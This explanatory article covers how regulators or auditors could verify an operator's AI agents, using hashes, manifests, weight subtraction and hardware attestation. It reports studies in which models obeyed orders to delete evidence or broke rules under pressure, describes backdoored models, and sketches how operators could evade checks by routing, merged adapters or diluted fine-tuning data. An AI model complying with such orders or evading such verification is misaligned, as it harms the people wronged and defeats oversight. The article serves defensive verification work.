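# How to verify which AI model and safeguards an organization is running

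## What can be changed, who could check, and what they would need to prove

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For example, it can read files, send messages, fill in forms and update records. An organization has an AI workforce if it gives agents work its employees would otherwise do. That organization is the operator, and the company that trained and released the model is the developer. They are usually different firms.

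Some agents may refuse unlawful or harmful instructions, such as an order to delete evidence of fraud. However, the operator controls much of the software that produces these refusals. If an operator retrained, replaced or reconfigured its agents so that they stopped refusing, a verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor, the developer or a court, might later want to establish that it had. The verifier would compare the running system with the approved version, meaning the model and settings that the operator declared or that a verifier examined.

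### Why refusals matter

The argument for verification comes mostly from writing about government. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that the human workforce of the US executive branch is itself a check on the president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, owe a duty to the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so some of them resist abuses. AI systems could instead be "unwaveringly obedient", with no fear of prosecution and no reputation to lose, and they could cover their tracks. One AI system might also eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy, which would let it do more damage than one bad official could. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that such systems would not leak information about abuses, whereas scandals from My Lai to Abu Ghraib came to light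 because employees spoke up.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, extends the same idea to private firms. People who seize power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of "many hands", and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help them, as an employee might refuse to break antitrust law.

Some experimental evidence supports the premise that people balk more often than machines. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, the humans carried out fully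 dishonest instructions 42% of the time and GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The die-roll stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, so the exact gap shouldn't carry much weight.

Newer models also differ widely from one another. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring staff messages at a fictional company. The chief executive, who had apparently harmed a whistleblower, ordered the model to delete that person's messages. Seven models obeyed in all ten runs, and four never obeyed. One of those four, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the whistleblower every time.

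Developers and operators, then, choose how obedient a model is. An AI workforce could be a firmer check than human staff, since every copy might refuse an improper order, or it could be no check at all. A manager who wants human staff to falsify records has to win over many people, but if the department consists of copies of one model, a single change to that model can remove the check.

For government, O'Keefe proposes prior approval, in which the president would describe the models, safeguards and permitted modifications to Congress, and Congress would vote. This helps only if somebody can tell afterwards whether the deployed system still matches the description. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list this among the questions that still need research.

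### Where an agent's refusals come from

Developers use more than one safeguard. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less harm. Refusals by a company's AI agent can come from the model's weights, the system prompt, filters, limits on tools, or routing.

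The weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Developers train a model on examples of better and worse responses until it tends to decline certain requests. This tendency is spread across the weights, so no single line in the file forbids fraud, for example. Fine-tuning can remove the tendency by training the existing model further, usually briefly and cheaply, on a comparatively small set of examples. It may rewrite the weights, or it may produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original file. A verifier who checked only the original file would miss the adapter.

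People already commonly remove safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It also says that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the model receives before any request. It tells the agent what its job is and may include legal rules, but it can also relax limits on the agent's behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes hard constraints, which no instruction can override, from defaults that an operator may switch off within Anthropic's policies. The hard constraints cover extremes such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on power grids. They don't cover ordinary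 commercial fraud, so whether Claude refuses to take part in it depends on Claude's judgement of the situation, including the system prompt.

A rule that exists only in the system prompt can be weak. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) asked 12 models to recommend a supplier, with a regulation about environmentally certified vendors in the system prompt. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models. Ten of the 12 always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a flat requirement and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Compliance also fell sharply when managers gave permission to make an exception. The experiment measured rule-following rather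 than refusal, but the lesson applies to both. Editing one sentence of a prompt can be enough to weaken a safeguard, and so can a manager's message that appears in no configuration file.

Filters are separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* documentation describes a typical set, which by default blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or worse. Every customer can change the thresholds, but switching the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. A customer can also specify a different filter configuration in a request, which overrides the standing one for that request only. An examiner who checked only the standing configuration would miss the override. None of the four categories covers falsified business records, so an operator that relied on them would have no filter against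 fraud.

Tools are the functions through which an agent acts. In Rivasseau's experiment, the agents could view, send and delete messages. Even the most compliant model could not have destroyed the evidence without the delete function, and GPT-5.2 could not have called for help without the send function. Limits on tools therefore work even when the model is willing to do wrong. An operator can remove these limits without changing the model, by widening the agent's permissions or no longer requiring human approval.

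Routing decides which model receives a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes routing used for safety. When a filter flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An operator could also use routing to evade safeguards, by sending a more compliant model the requests that the approved model would refuse. This is a form of substitution, which means serving a different model from the one declared. It complicates verification because the approved model is present and unaltered, and answers most of the requests.

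### Who can reach what

How much of this a verifier can inspect depends largely on whose computers run the model. These are usually the developer's servers, a rented cloud or the operator's own machines.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can reach | What a regulator can reach | What a hired auditor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Weights, filters and its own routing; prompts and requests as far as the contract allows | The operator's prompts, tool settings and logs; the developer's side only with legal power over the developer, or its cooperation | What the operator shows, plus the model's answers; normally not the weights |
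| Rented cloud | Little, unless the customer's settings share usage data | The operator's account and logs; the cloud company's records on formal demand | What the operator's account displays; the weights if the operator loaded its own |
| Operator's own machines | Nothing after the download | In principle everything on site, though the operator's staff produce it | Whatever the engagement contract grants, up to the weights |

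A developer has the most control over a model that runs on its own servers. An operator can't retrain the model without the developer's knowledge, because any fine-tuning goes through the developer's service. The developer can also withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI, which reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

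A developer may have limited access to its customers' logs. Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that a September 2026 Anthropic scheme lets corporate customers keep the logs themselves. Anthropic runs the automated detection, but its employees take no part in human review. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

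Changes to the model can also come from its developer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's use for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers accused the company of sabotage. So an operator might declare a model in good faith and be wrong about how it behaves.

Running a model on a rented cloud brings in a third company. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that developers have no access to the Bedrock accounts in which their models run, though AWS's *Data retention* documentation now lists a setting, required by certain models, that allows Amazon to keep a customer's data and share it with the developer. Under another setting, Amazon stores nothing. An operator can also rent bare machines and load whatever weights it chooses.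 The cloud company would then know how many processors it had rented out and for how long, but not necessarily which model ran on them.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't help verify what is running, so the verifier has to rely on what the operator provides. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can't monitor these copies centrally or recall them, and that users can easily disable any external filter that came with the model. One such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had over three million downloads a month.

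A verifier with complete access still has to choose how to check the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish black-box checks, which probe a model's outputs, from white-box checks, which look for malicious patterns in the weights. They consider both underdeveloped.

### An insurer, an examiner and four questions

Suppose an insurer handles claims with 2,000 agents that all run on one approved open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights; at two bytes each, the file takes up about 140 gigabytes.) The approved model refuses to backdate claim files, which means entering a date earlier than the true one, for instance to make a late decision appear to have met a legal deadline. On 10 March the insurer fine-tunes the agents to stop refusing. An examiner from the insurance regulator arrives 194 days later, on 20 September.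 The available evidence depends on whether the insurer owns or rents the machines.

An examiner who asks whether the insurer tampered with its agents is asking four separate questions, and answering one may not help answer the others.

To check whether an organization is running the approved version, the examiner can compare files, for example by using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. Matching weights don't show whether the system prompt, tools or routing have changed. A mismatch doesn't prove misconduct, because companies routinely update software, and an insurer might fine-tune a model to write better claims letters.

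To check whether the model still refuses improper requests, the examiner needs to see how it behaves and have a baseline for comparison. Rivasseau's 16 models included Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model of the same size as the insurer's. Although no one had retrained it to do so, it obeyed the order to delete evidence in seven of ten runs and declined in three. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result shows why a baseline is needed. If the insurer's agents agreed to backdate a file seven times out of ten, the examiner could not attribute this to the events of 10 March without knowing how the approved version responds to the same request.

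*Was it the same last spring?* Suppose the insurer put the original file back on 19 September. The next day, an examiner would correctly find that the weights match and the agents refuse to backdate files, even though the agents had spent more than six months doing so. No test of the system in September can establish what ran in April. For that, the examiner needs evidence from that time, such as logs, backups, a supplier's records or the claim files themselves.

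*Was the change deliberate?* Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". This definition suits a company whose model has been sabotaged by an outsider. It fits the insurer less well, because the insurer's own managers authorized the change and hid it only from people outside the firm. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe before, so the insurer could also say that it trained the agents on old correspondence and accidentally removed their refusals.

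The agents' logs might help a little. In experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, the rule appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Logs like that would show that an agent's reasoning included the rule when it entered the false date, but not what the managers wanted in March. The insurer holds two things that would be better evidence: the messages in which someone asked for the fine-tuning examples, and the examples themselves, particularly if they were backdated claim files.

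## Fingerprints of the weights and settings

The examiner who arrives at the insurer on 20 September can use hashes to check quickly whether the model's 70 billion numbers are the approved ones, without reading through them. The developer or regulator computes a hash of the approved file, and the examiner computes one of the insurer's file. If the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

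### From a file to a dated record

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, processes a file in 64-byte blocks. It mixes each block into a running 256-bit value and outputs the final value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can also publish the hash of a secret model, because nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.

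A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one and can show which part of a 140-gigabyte model file has changed, which a single hash of the whole file can't. The developer hashes each layer of the model separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight layers, eight hashes become four, then two, then one. If the insurer's root differs from the approved root, the examiner can compare the hashes one level down, follow the branches that differ and find the altered layers. Checking one of the eight layers against the root requires only that layer and three other hashes, or ten other hashes if the model is split into 1,024 pieces.

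*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing such a root for models too large to hash at once. It is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, and was due to expire in October 2026, so it is not binding. It applies the same tree to training data, which would let a company prove that a document was in its training set without handing over the rest. If the insurer had signed a root for its fine-tuning examples in March, an examiner who obtained the list of hashes could confirm that those examples included a particular backdated claim file.

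Hashes can also reveal edits to a log. Suppose entry 412 in the insurer's deployment log records that an engineer loaded new weights on 10 March, and entry 413 contains the hash of entry 412. If someone later edits entry 412, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 413. Updating entry 413 changes its own hash, which then no longer matches the one in entry 414, and so on to the end of the log. However, an insurer with the only copy could recompute the whole chain in seconds. The chain is useful as evidence only if somebody else has kept one of the later hashes. If the regulator had received the log's latest hash on 1 April, the insurer could not change the March entries without the recomputed hash differing from the regulator's copy.

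A public transparency log provides that outside copy. An independent organization accepts entries, arranges them in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed, timestamped root. Outsiders keep the old roots and check that each new tree still contains everything in the previous one. If the insurer entered the hash of its configuration on 2 February, the configuration existed by that date. The insurer can't add an entry in September and backdate it to February. The entry doesn't show that the insurer ever used that configuration, or that it used nothing else.

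Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a transparency log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software. The log prevents secret deployment only if a mechanism blocks unlogged software from running or customers refuse to trust it. Nothing would have forced the insurer to log its retrained model.

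### What belongs in the manifest

A manifest is a single signed list containing the hash of every component that affects an agent's refusals. The manifest for the insurer's claims agents would have to include at least the following.

| Component | What the manifest should list | What the insurer could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash for each layer, and the root | The model itself, by retraining it |
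| Adapters | Each adapter's hash and which agents load it, or a statement that there are none | The model's behaviour, with the original file intact |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The files that split text into units and lay out each conversation | Text that surrounds every request |
| System prompt | The full text, or the template that produces it | Rules about dates and records |
| Filters | The filter programs, their thresholds and any permitted overrides | What the filters block |
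| Tool permissions | The functions each agent can call, and which of them need human approval | An agent's power to edit a closed claim file |
| Routing rules | Which model receives which requests, including fallbacks | The model that answers the awkward requests |
| Serving software | The program that loads the model, and its launch options | Which of these files the system actually uses |

The check also has to fail if it finds a file that isn't listed in the manifest, such as an extra adapter. Some settings exist only while the system runs, such as a prompt the software assembles for each claim or a filter override for a single request. A manifest can cover the program that assembles the prompt and the rule that permits overrides, but the examiner would need request logs to see what the agents received on a given day.

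The software industry has begun to sign models in roughly this way. Google (2025) explains that a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights", so a user who downloads one can't tell by looking whether an attacker has altered it. The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, published a format for such signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program hashes every file in the bundle, including weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC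 and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, have adopted the format.

These signatures protect a user against tampering between the publisher and the user. But here the insurer is both the user and the one who tampered with the model. It could retrain the model on 10 March, write a new manifest, sign it with its own key and pass verification that afternoon. The examiner therefore has to compare the insurer's files with a manifest that the developer signed or the regulator kept. The Trusted Computing Group similarly says that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

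AI bills of materials, which are inventories of what went into a system, are less useful as proof. They are usually in the standard CycloneDX or SPDX format. Sharif notes that both formats record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification. The examiner could use the insurer's bill of materials as a list of things to hash, but not as evidence that the list is complete or accurate.

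### When the hashes don't match

If the insurer's weights have the wrong hash, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show what or how much. Retraining the model to backdate files would produce an unrelated-looking hash, and so would correcting a typo in the file's description.

Compression is the most likely innocent explanation. Operators often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which would shrink the insurer's file from 140 gigabytes to about 35. This rounds the weights, which changes the hash of every layer. Converting the model to another serving program's file format also changes the file's hash, even if the weights stay the same.

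Sharif proposes that whoever compresses a model sign a record linking the two versions. It would list the hash of the original, the hash of the result, the tool used and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, since unusually large errors might be a sign of tampering. Without such a record, the examiner can try to recreate the insurer's file by compressing the approved model with the same tool and settings. If the process is repeatable and the insurer compressed the approved model without altering it, the two files will have the same hash. The examiner should still test the compressed model, because attackers can prepare a model to look harmless at full precision and misbehave once compressed. Sharif cites 2025 research on such attacks and puts their success rate at 88.7%.

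### Subtracting one model from another

An examiner can also subtract the approved weights from the insurer's weights if both sets are arranged the same way. This requires access to both sets, so it suits open-weight models.

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. An adapter of rank 16 stores its changes to this matrix as two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the full matrix. Multiplying the two thin matrices produces a full-sized table of changes. The insurer can add this table to the original weights and delete the adapter, leaving no separate file for the examiner to find.

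The adapter is still recognizable in the difference. Nearly all of the 16.8 million entries may have changed, but every row of changes is a mixture of the same 16 rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, breaks a matrix into simple patterns ranked by strength, or singular value. Here, 16 of the 4,096 singular values would be large and the rest close to zero. Retraining all the weights directly usually doesn't produce such a sharp cut-off.

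The same procedure can help separate retraining from compression. If rounding errors behave like random noise with a typical size of *s*, the largest singular value they produce in a matrix of this size is about 128*s*. An adapter whose changes to individual weights are typically half as big as the rounding errors would still stand out clearly, because it would have 16 singular values of about 512*s*.

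None of this shows what the training was for. An adapter trained to make the agents write kinder letters can have the same rank and change the same matrices as one trained to make them backdate files. Two research projects from 2025 tried to infer the purpose of training from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the range of activation along each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside it. They tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups,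 the method flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. They attributed the lower rate in the ninth, 67%, to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations.

They then tried the method as an audit tool on three widely used open-weight models, comparing each with the version from before it was trained to follow instructions. They passed a million transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the transcripts that activated each direction most and least. About 5% of the descriptions for Llama and Qwen mentioned refusals, compared with 1.6% for OLMo. This suggests that training related to refusals can leave traces that an auditor can find without seeing the training data.

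The method finds only what the test conversations bring out. If the examiner's transcripts contain no request to backdate a claim, the relevant direction may never activate. A clean result is also weak evidence because the method can miss topics in the training data. Political material made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's training data, yet none of the descriptions mentioned politics. The examiner also needs the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed altered models without them, detection was perfect for some models and near random for others.

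Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each sample, and averaged the results. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the difference added, the model answered a request for a joke with slogans about risk.

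An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, asking each at most five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, with 50 questions. The better-informed agent got most of the specifics right for only 30% of the models. In a smaller test, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier ancestor, which would help an examiner who couldn't obtain the exact approved version.

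An operator could defeat this fairly easily. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Even one part in ten weakened the traces considerably. Some models learned the intended material less well after mixing, but the insurer might accept that. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. None of the 33 models had been trained specifically to stop refusing, so the 91% can't be assumed to apply to the insurer's case.

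Subtraction gives the examiner strong evidence that someone retrained the model, and of how extensively, as well as a useful lead on why. These findings would justify demanding the training examples.

### Slot machines and voting machines

Gambling and election regulators have used hashes to check software for years. Both cases show that the reliability of a check depends heavily on who runs it and which copy of the software they use.

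Nevada's rules for slot machines are stricter than any that now apply to AI agents. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer may modify a gaming device, and only with prior written approval except in an emergency. The rule covers the software that decides wins and losses and the software that verifies it. It doesn't cover purely decorative graphics and sound, so a casino game can get new artwork without a review. A regulator of AI agents would also have to decide which changes need approval, and changes to the system prompt almost certainly would.

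The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a machine to verify its programs whenever it powers up, resets or has its door opened, and not to run if they don't match the approved versions. It must also check for programs that shouldn't be there. Games that run from a central server need a check at least every 24 hours, with the results kept for 90 days. The server's log must record who changed a program, when and why, and no one may obtain administrator access alone.

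Inspectors can also ask the machine for a hash on demand. One version, called HMAC, mixes a key into the calculation, so if the inspector chooses a new key on the spot, the machine can't replay an old answer. But it could still compute the right answer from a hidden copy of the approved program.

A daily check like Nevada's would have made the insurer's last-minute swap much less useful. The log entry for the 10 March change could lawfully have been deleted in June, but on 20 September a 90-day log would still go back to 22 June and show a failed check on every day until the insurer restored the original file.

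These checks can fail if the inspector is dishonest, as Ronald Dale Harris was when he worked in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's own laboratory. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, he secretly wrote a program for the laptops that agents used to check slot machines in the field. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed a cheat that paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of bets. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but said nobody knew the true total. The board's chairman called the scheme "possibly the most serious cheating effort in the history of gambling", according to the Las Vegas Sun's *AG secretly probed gaming board*.

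By late 1994 Harris had also found a way to predict the results of some electronic games without touching the machines. Hashing the software on those machines would not have exposed the scheme, because it was exactly what the regulator had approved. He was caught after an accomplice won a $100,000 keno jackpot in Atlantic City.

The voting-machine case involved carelessness rather than a proven crime. In August 2020, Brian Mechler, an examiner for the state of Texas, tested a voting system from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US voting-machine manufacturer. The procedure was to export a machine's software to one USB drive, put the trusted hashes on another, and run the company's script on a separate computer to compare them. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, reports that the script indicated a match even when he accidentally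 left out the file of trusted hashes.

The script called a standard program that lists the differences between two files, and treated an empty list as a match. When one file was missing, the program produced an error message and no list, and the script ignored the error and reported a match. The same bug affected the scripts for the company's other scanners and ballot-marking machines. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* found no sign that the federal testing laboratories had checked whether such tools worked, only that they had checked whether manufacturers supplied them.

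Mechler found two further problems. First, ES&S staff had sometimes run the check in place of the election officials, which he called a conflict of interest at best. The company told Zero Day that officials had always run it. Second, the instructions for the computers that manage elections said to create a set of "golden" hashes just after installation and use those for later checks. This could show that the software hadn't changed since installation, but not that it was the certified version. Similarly, an insurer that retrained its model on 10 March and recorded its reference hash on 11 March would pass the same test indefinitely.

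Texas also had mismatches that the manufacturer said were harmless. Some machines failed the check because a small image file had a different copyright date, and ES&S told officials to treat this as a match. A state lawyer replied that local officials had only the company's word for it, since the check could not distinguish an expected mismatch from a malicious one. The testing laboratories eventually examined the image and agreed with ES&S. An AI examiner told that a mismatch came from compressing the model would need a similar independent examination, because the hash could not settle the question.

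A more basic weakness, described by Appel and Greenhalgh in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, is that someone who can replace the software on a machine can also replace the part that computes the hash and make it output the expected answer. The examiner at the insurer should therefore copy the files to a separate computer, run a checking program that the insurer didn't supply, and get the reference hashes from the developer or regulator. It would also be sensible to test the program beforehand by running it with a deliberately altered file, which would have exposed some faulty checkers, and with a file missing, which would have exposed the faulty checker in Texas.

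Even then, the examiner would have hashed only the files in storage. The approved weights can stay on disk while the processors run a different set from memory, and only evidence from the running machine could reveal the mismatch.

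## Hardware that signs a statement of what it is running

Attestation is one way to get evidence from the running machine. As software loads, a chip measures it and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner can't normally read. An examiner can then check what a server is running without relying on the insurer's staff to report it.

The technique depends on a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates by encrypting its memory and shutting out other software. That includes the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that early versions could protect only small, specially written programs, but newer ones from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary software. A major use is letting companies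 rent cloud servers without the cloud company seeing their data. In the insurer's case, the examiner instead distrusts the customer, who chooses what to load.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose that the insurer had agreed to run its claims agents in a trusted execution environment, and that the examiner checked them on 15 April, five weeks after the fine-tuning.

The examiner first sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine's reply has to include it, so the insurer can't reuse a reply it recorded in February.

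The machine already holds a measurement of its software in a special register. At start-up, the hardware hashed each component, hashed the result together with the register's old value, and stored the new hash in the register. Software can add to this register but can't set it to an arbitrary value. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

The weights usually load after the hardware has measured the program that serves the model, so that program hashes the weights and adds the result to the report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains why the examiner can trust this hash. The program's source code is public and the hardware has measured the program, so the examiner can read the code and confirm that it hashes the weights correctly. This answers Appel and Greenhalgh's objection about voting machines, because replacing the part that computes the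 hash would change the hardware's measurement.

The chip then signs the report, including the nonce. The manufacturer put a unique secret key into the chip at the factory, and the manufacturer's certificates link the signature to that chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for whoever receives the report: the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted manifest, and the nonce must be the one just sent. The examiner would also compare the weights' hash with the one in the manifest.

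If the insurer loaded its retrained model with the approved program, the weights would have the wrong hash. Altering the program to report the approved hash would give the program the wrong measurement.

The examiner also needs to know that the machine that responds to the nonce is the one answering requests. To show this, the program creates a new key pair inside the protected area and puts the public key in the signed report. The examiner encrypts test requests with that key, and only the program that the chip measured can read them.

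### Attesting the graphics chip

Large language models mostly run on graphics chips, which are separate from a server's main processor. A report from the processor alone would show that the approved program had started, but not that its calculations ran on a genuine graphics chip in a protected mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that someone could also bypass the protection by using a chip's debugging features, such as memory dumps.

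Some graphics chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can provide their own attestation. At start-up, the program on the main processor requests the graphics chip's report, checks it, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and attaches the report to its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe extending the processor's protected area to include a connected chip that lacks these features.

An alternative is to let an untrusted graphics chip do the work and have the processor check the answers. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) does this for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the processor can pick a secret random column of numbers *r*, multiply B by *r* and then A by the result, and compare this with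 C times *r*. A wrong product will almost certainly fail this check. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, whereas computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion.

### From an audit to a single answer

The examiner wants to know how the approved model behaves, and a claimant may want to know whether that model wrote a particular letter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that connects these two questions in three steps.

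1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big, a program in a protected area compresses it and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions. This is much like the record Sharif proposed for compressed models, except that the hardware vouches for it.
2. **Audit.** The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a protected area, one the weights and the other the tests. Neither sees the other's files. The program runs the tests and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score in a transparency log.
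3. **Use.** Another protected area loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. It then returns each answer with a signed record that ties together the model, the request, the answer and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protected areas that had no graphics chip. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The protected area probably did not cause the lower score, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs on unprotected processors. The rate of toxic output was 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model.

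Speed was a bigger problem. The protected model produced 1.84 tokens a second and the graphics chip 202, so a 300-token letter to a claimant would have taken almost three minutes instead of a second and a half. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on a similar unprotected processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from doing without a graphics chip. The overall cost was about 48 times that of the graphics chip. (The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the unprotected processor.)

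### Records for every request

Two designs from 2026 use graphics chips and have much lower overheads. Both run on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, each with its own attestation.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system they built for regulators who want to observe AI agents before they go on the market. It hashes the weights once per run, and the request and answer each time the model is called. A signed record ties the three hashes to the graphics chip's attestation. An examiner who has the hash of the approved weights can then tell whether a particular answer came from them.

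KNOX also restricts and records the agent's tool calls. For each task, a planning model lists the tool calls it expects, and a monitor blocks any call that departs from the list. Every call, permitted or blocked, goes into a chain of hashes like the insurer's deployment log in the previous section. The hardware signs the end of the chain, so verification would fail if anyone removed or reordered an entry. An examiner could verify the record months later without access to the machine.

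Each hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. To save time, the program creates its own signing key, has the hardware certify it once, and uses it to sign the other records in about 0.1 milliseconds each. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time in every test. This doesn't include the slowdown from using a trusted execution environment, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

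For the insurer's claims agents, KNOX's record would be more useful than its blocking. KNOX mainly looks for departures from the user's instructions, such as those caused by a malicious web page. If a manager told an agent to backdate a claim, the plan could include the false date and the monitor could allow it. A separate check uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with two privacy laws. It blocked 82% to 100% of the unlawful disclosures, depending on the agent's model, and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones, but the test did not cover insurance law. Even if the monitor allowed the edit to the claim file, the record would still contain it, including the false date.

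*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) aims to let several parties query confidential data without revealing it to one another, but its signed record is close to what a verifier of AI agents would want. The record covers the base model with its adapter, the system prompt, the input, the output and the verifier's nonce, so in principle changing an adapter or one sentence of the system prompt would change the record.

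Hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 58 to 65 seconds and was done only once, at start-up. At that rate, hashing the insurer's 140-gigabyte file would take about nine minutes. After that, hardware attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. Duddu and He also reduced the number of signatures by arranging several users' records in a Merkle tree and having the hardware sign only the root.

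The largest model either project tested had 14 billion parameters, fewer than the insurer's model has. The H100 used for the Trusted Model Environment had 94 gigabytes of memory. The insurer would need at least two such chips, and the examiner would have to check both chips and the connection between them. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for using several graphics chips together as a limit of the technology. The insurer could fit the model on one chip by compressing it to 35 gigabytes, if the regulator approved the compressed version.

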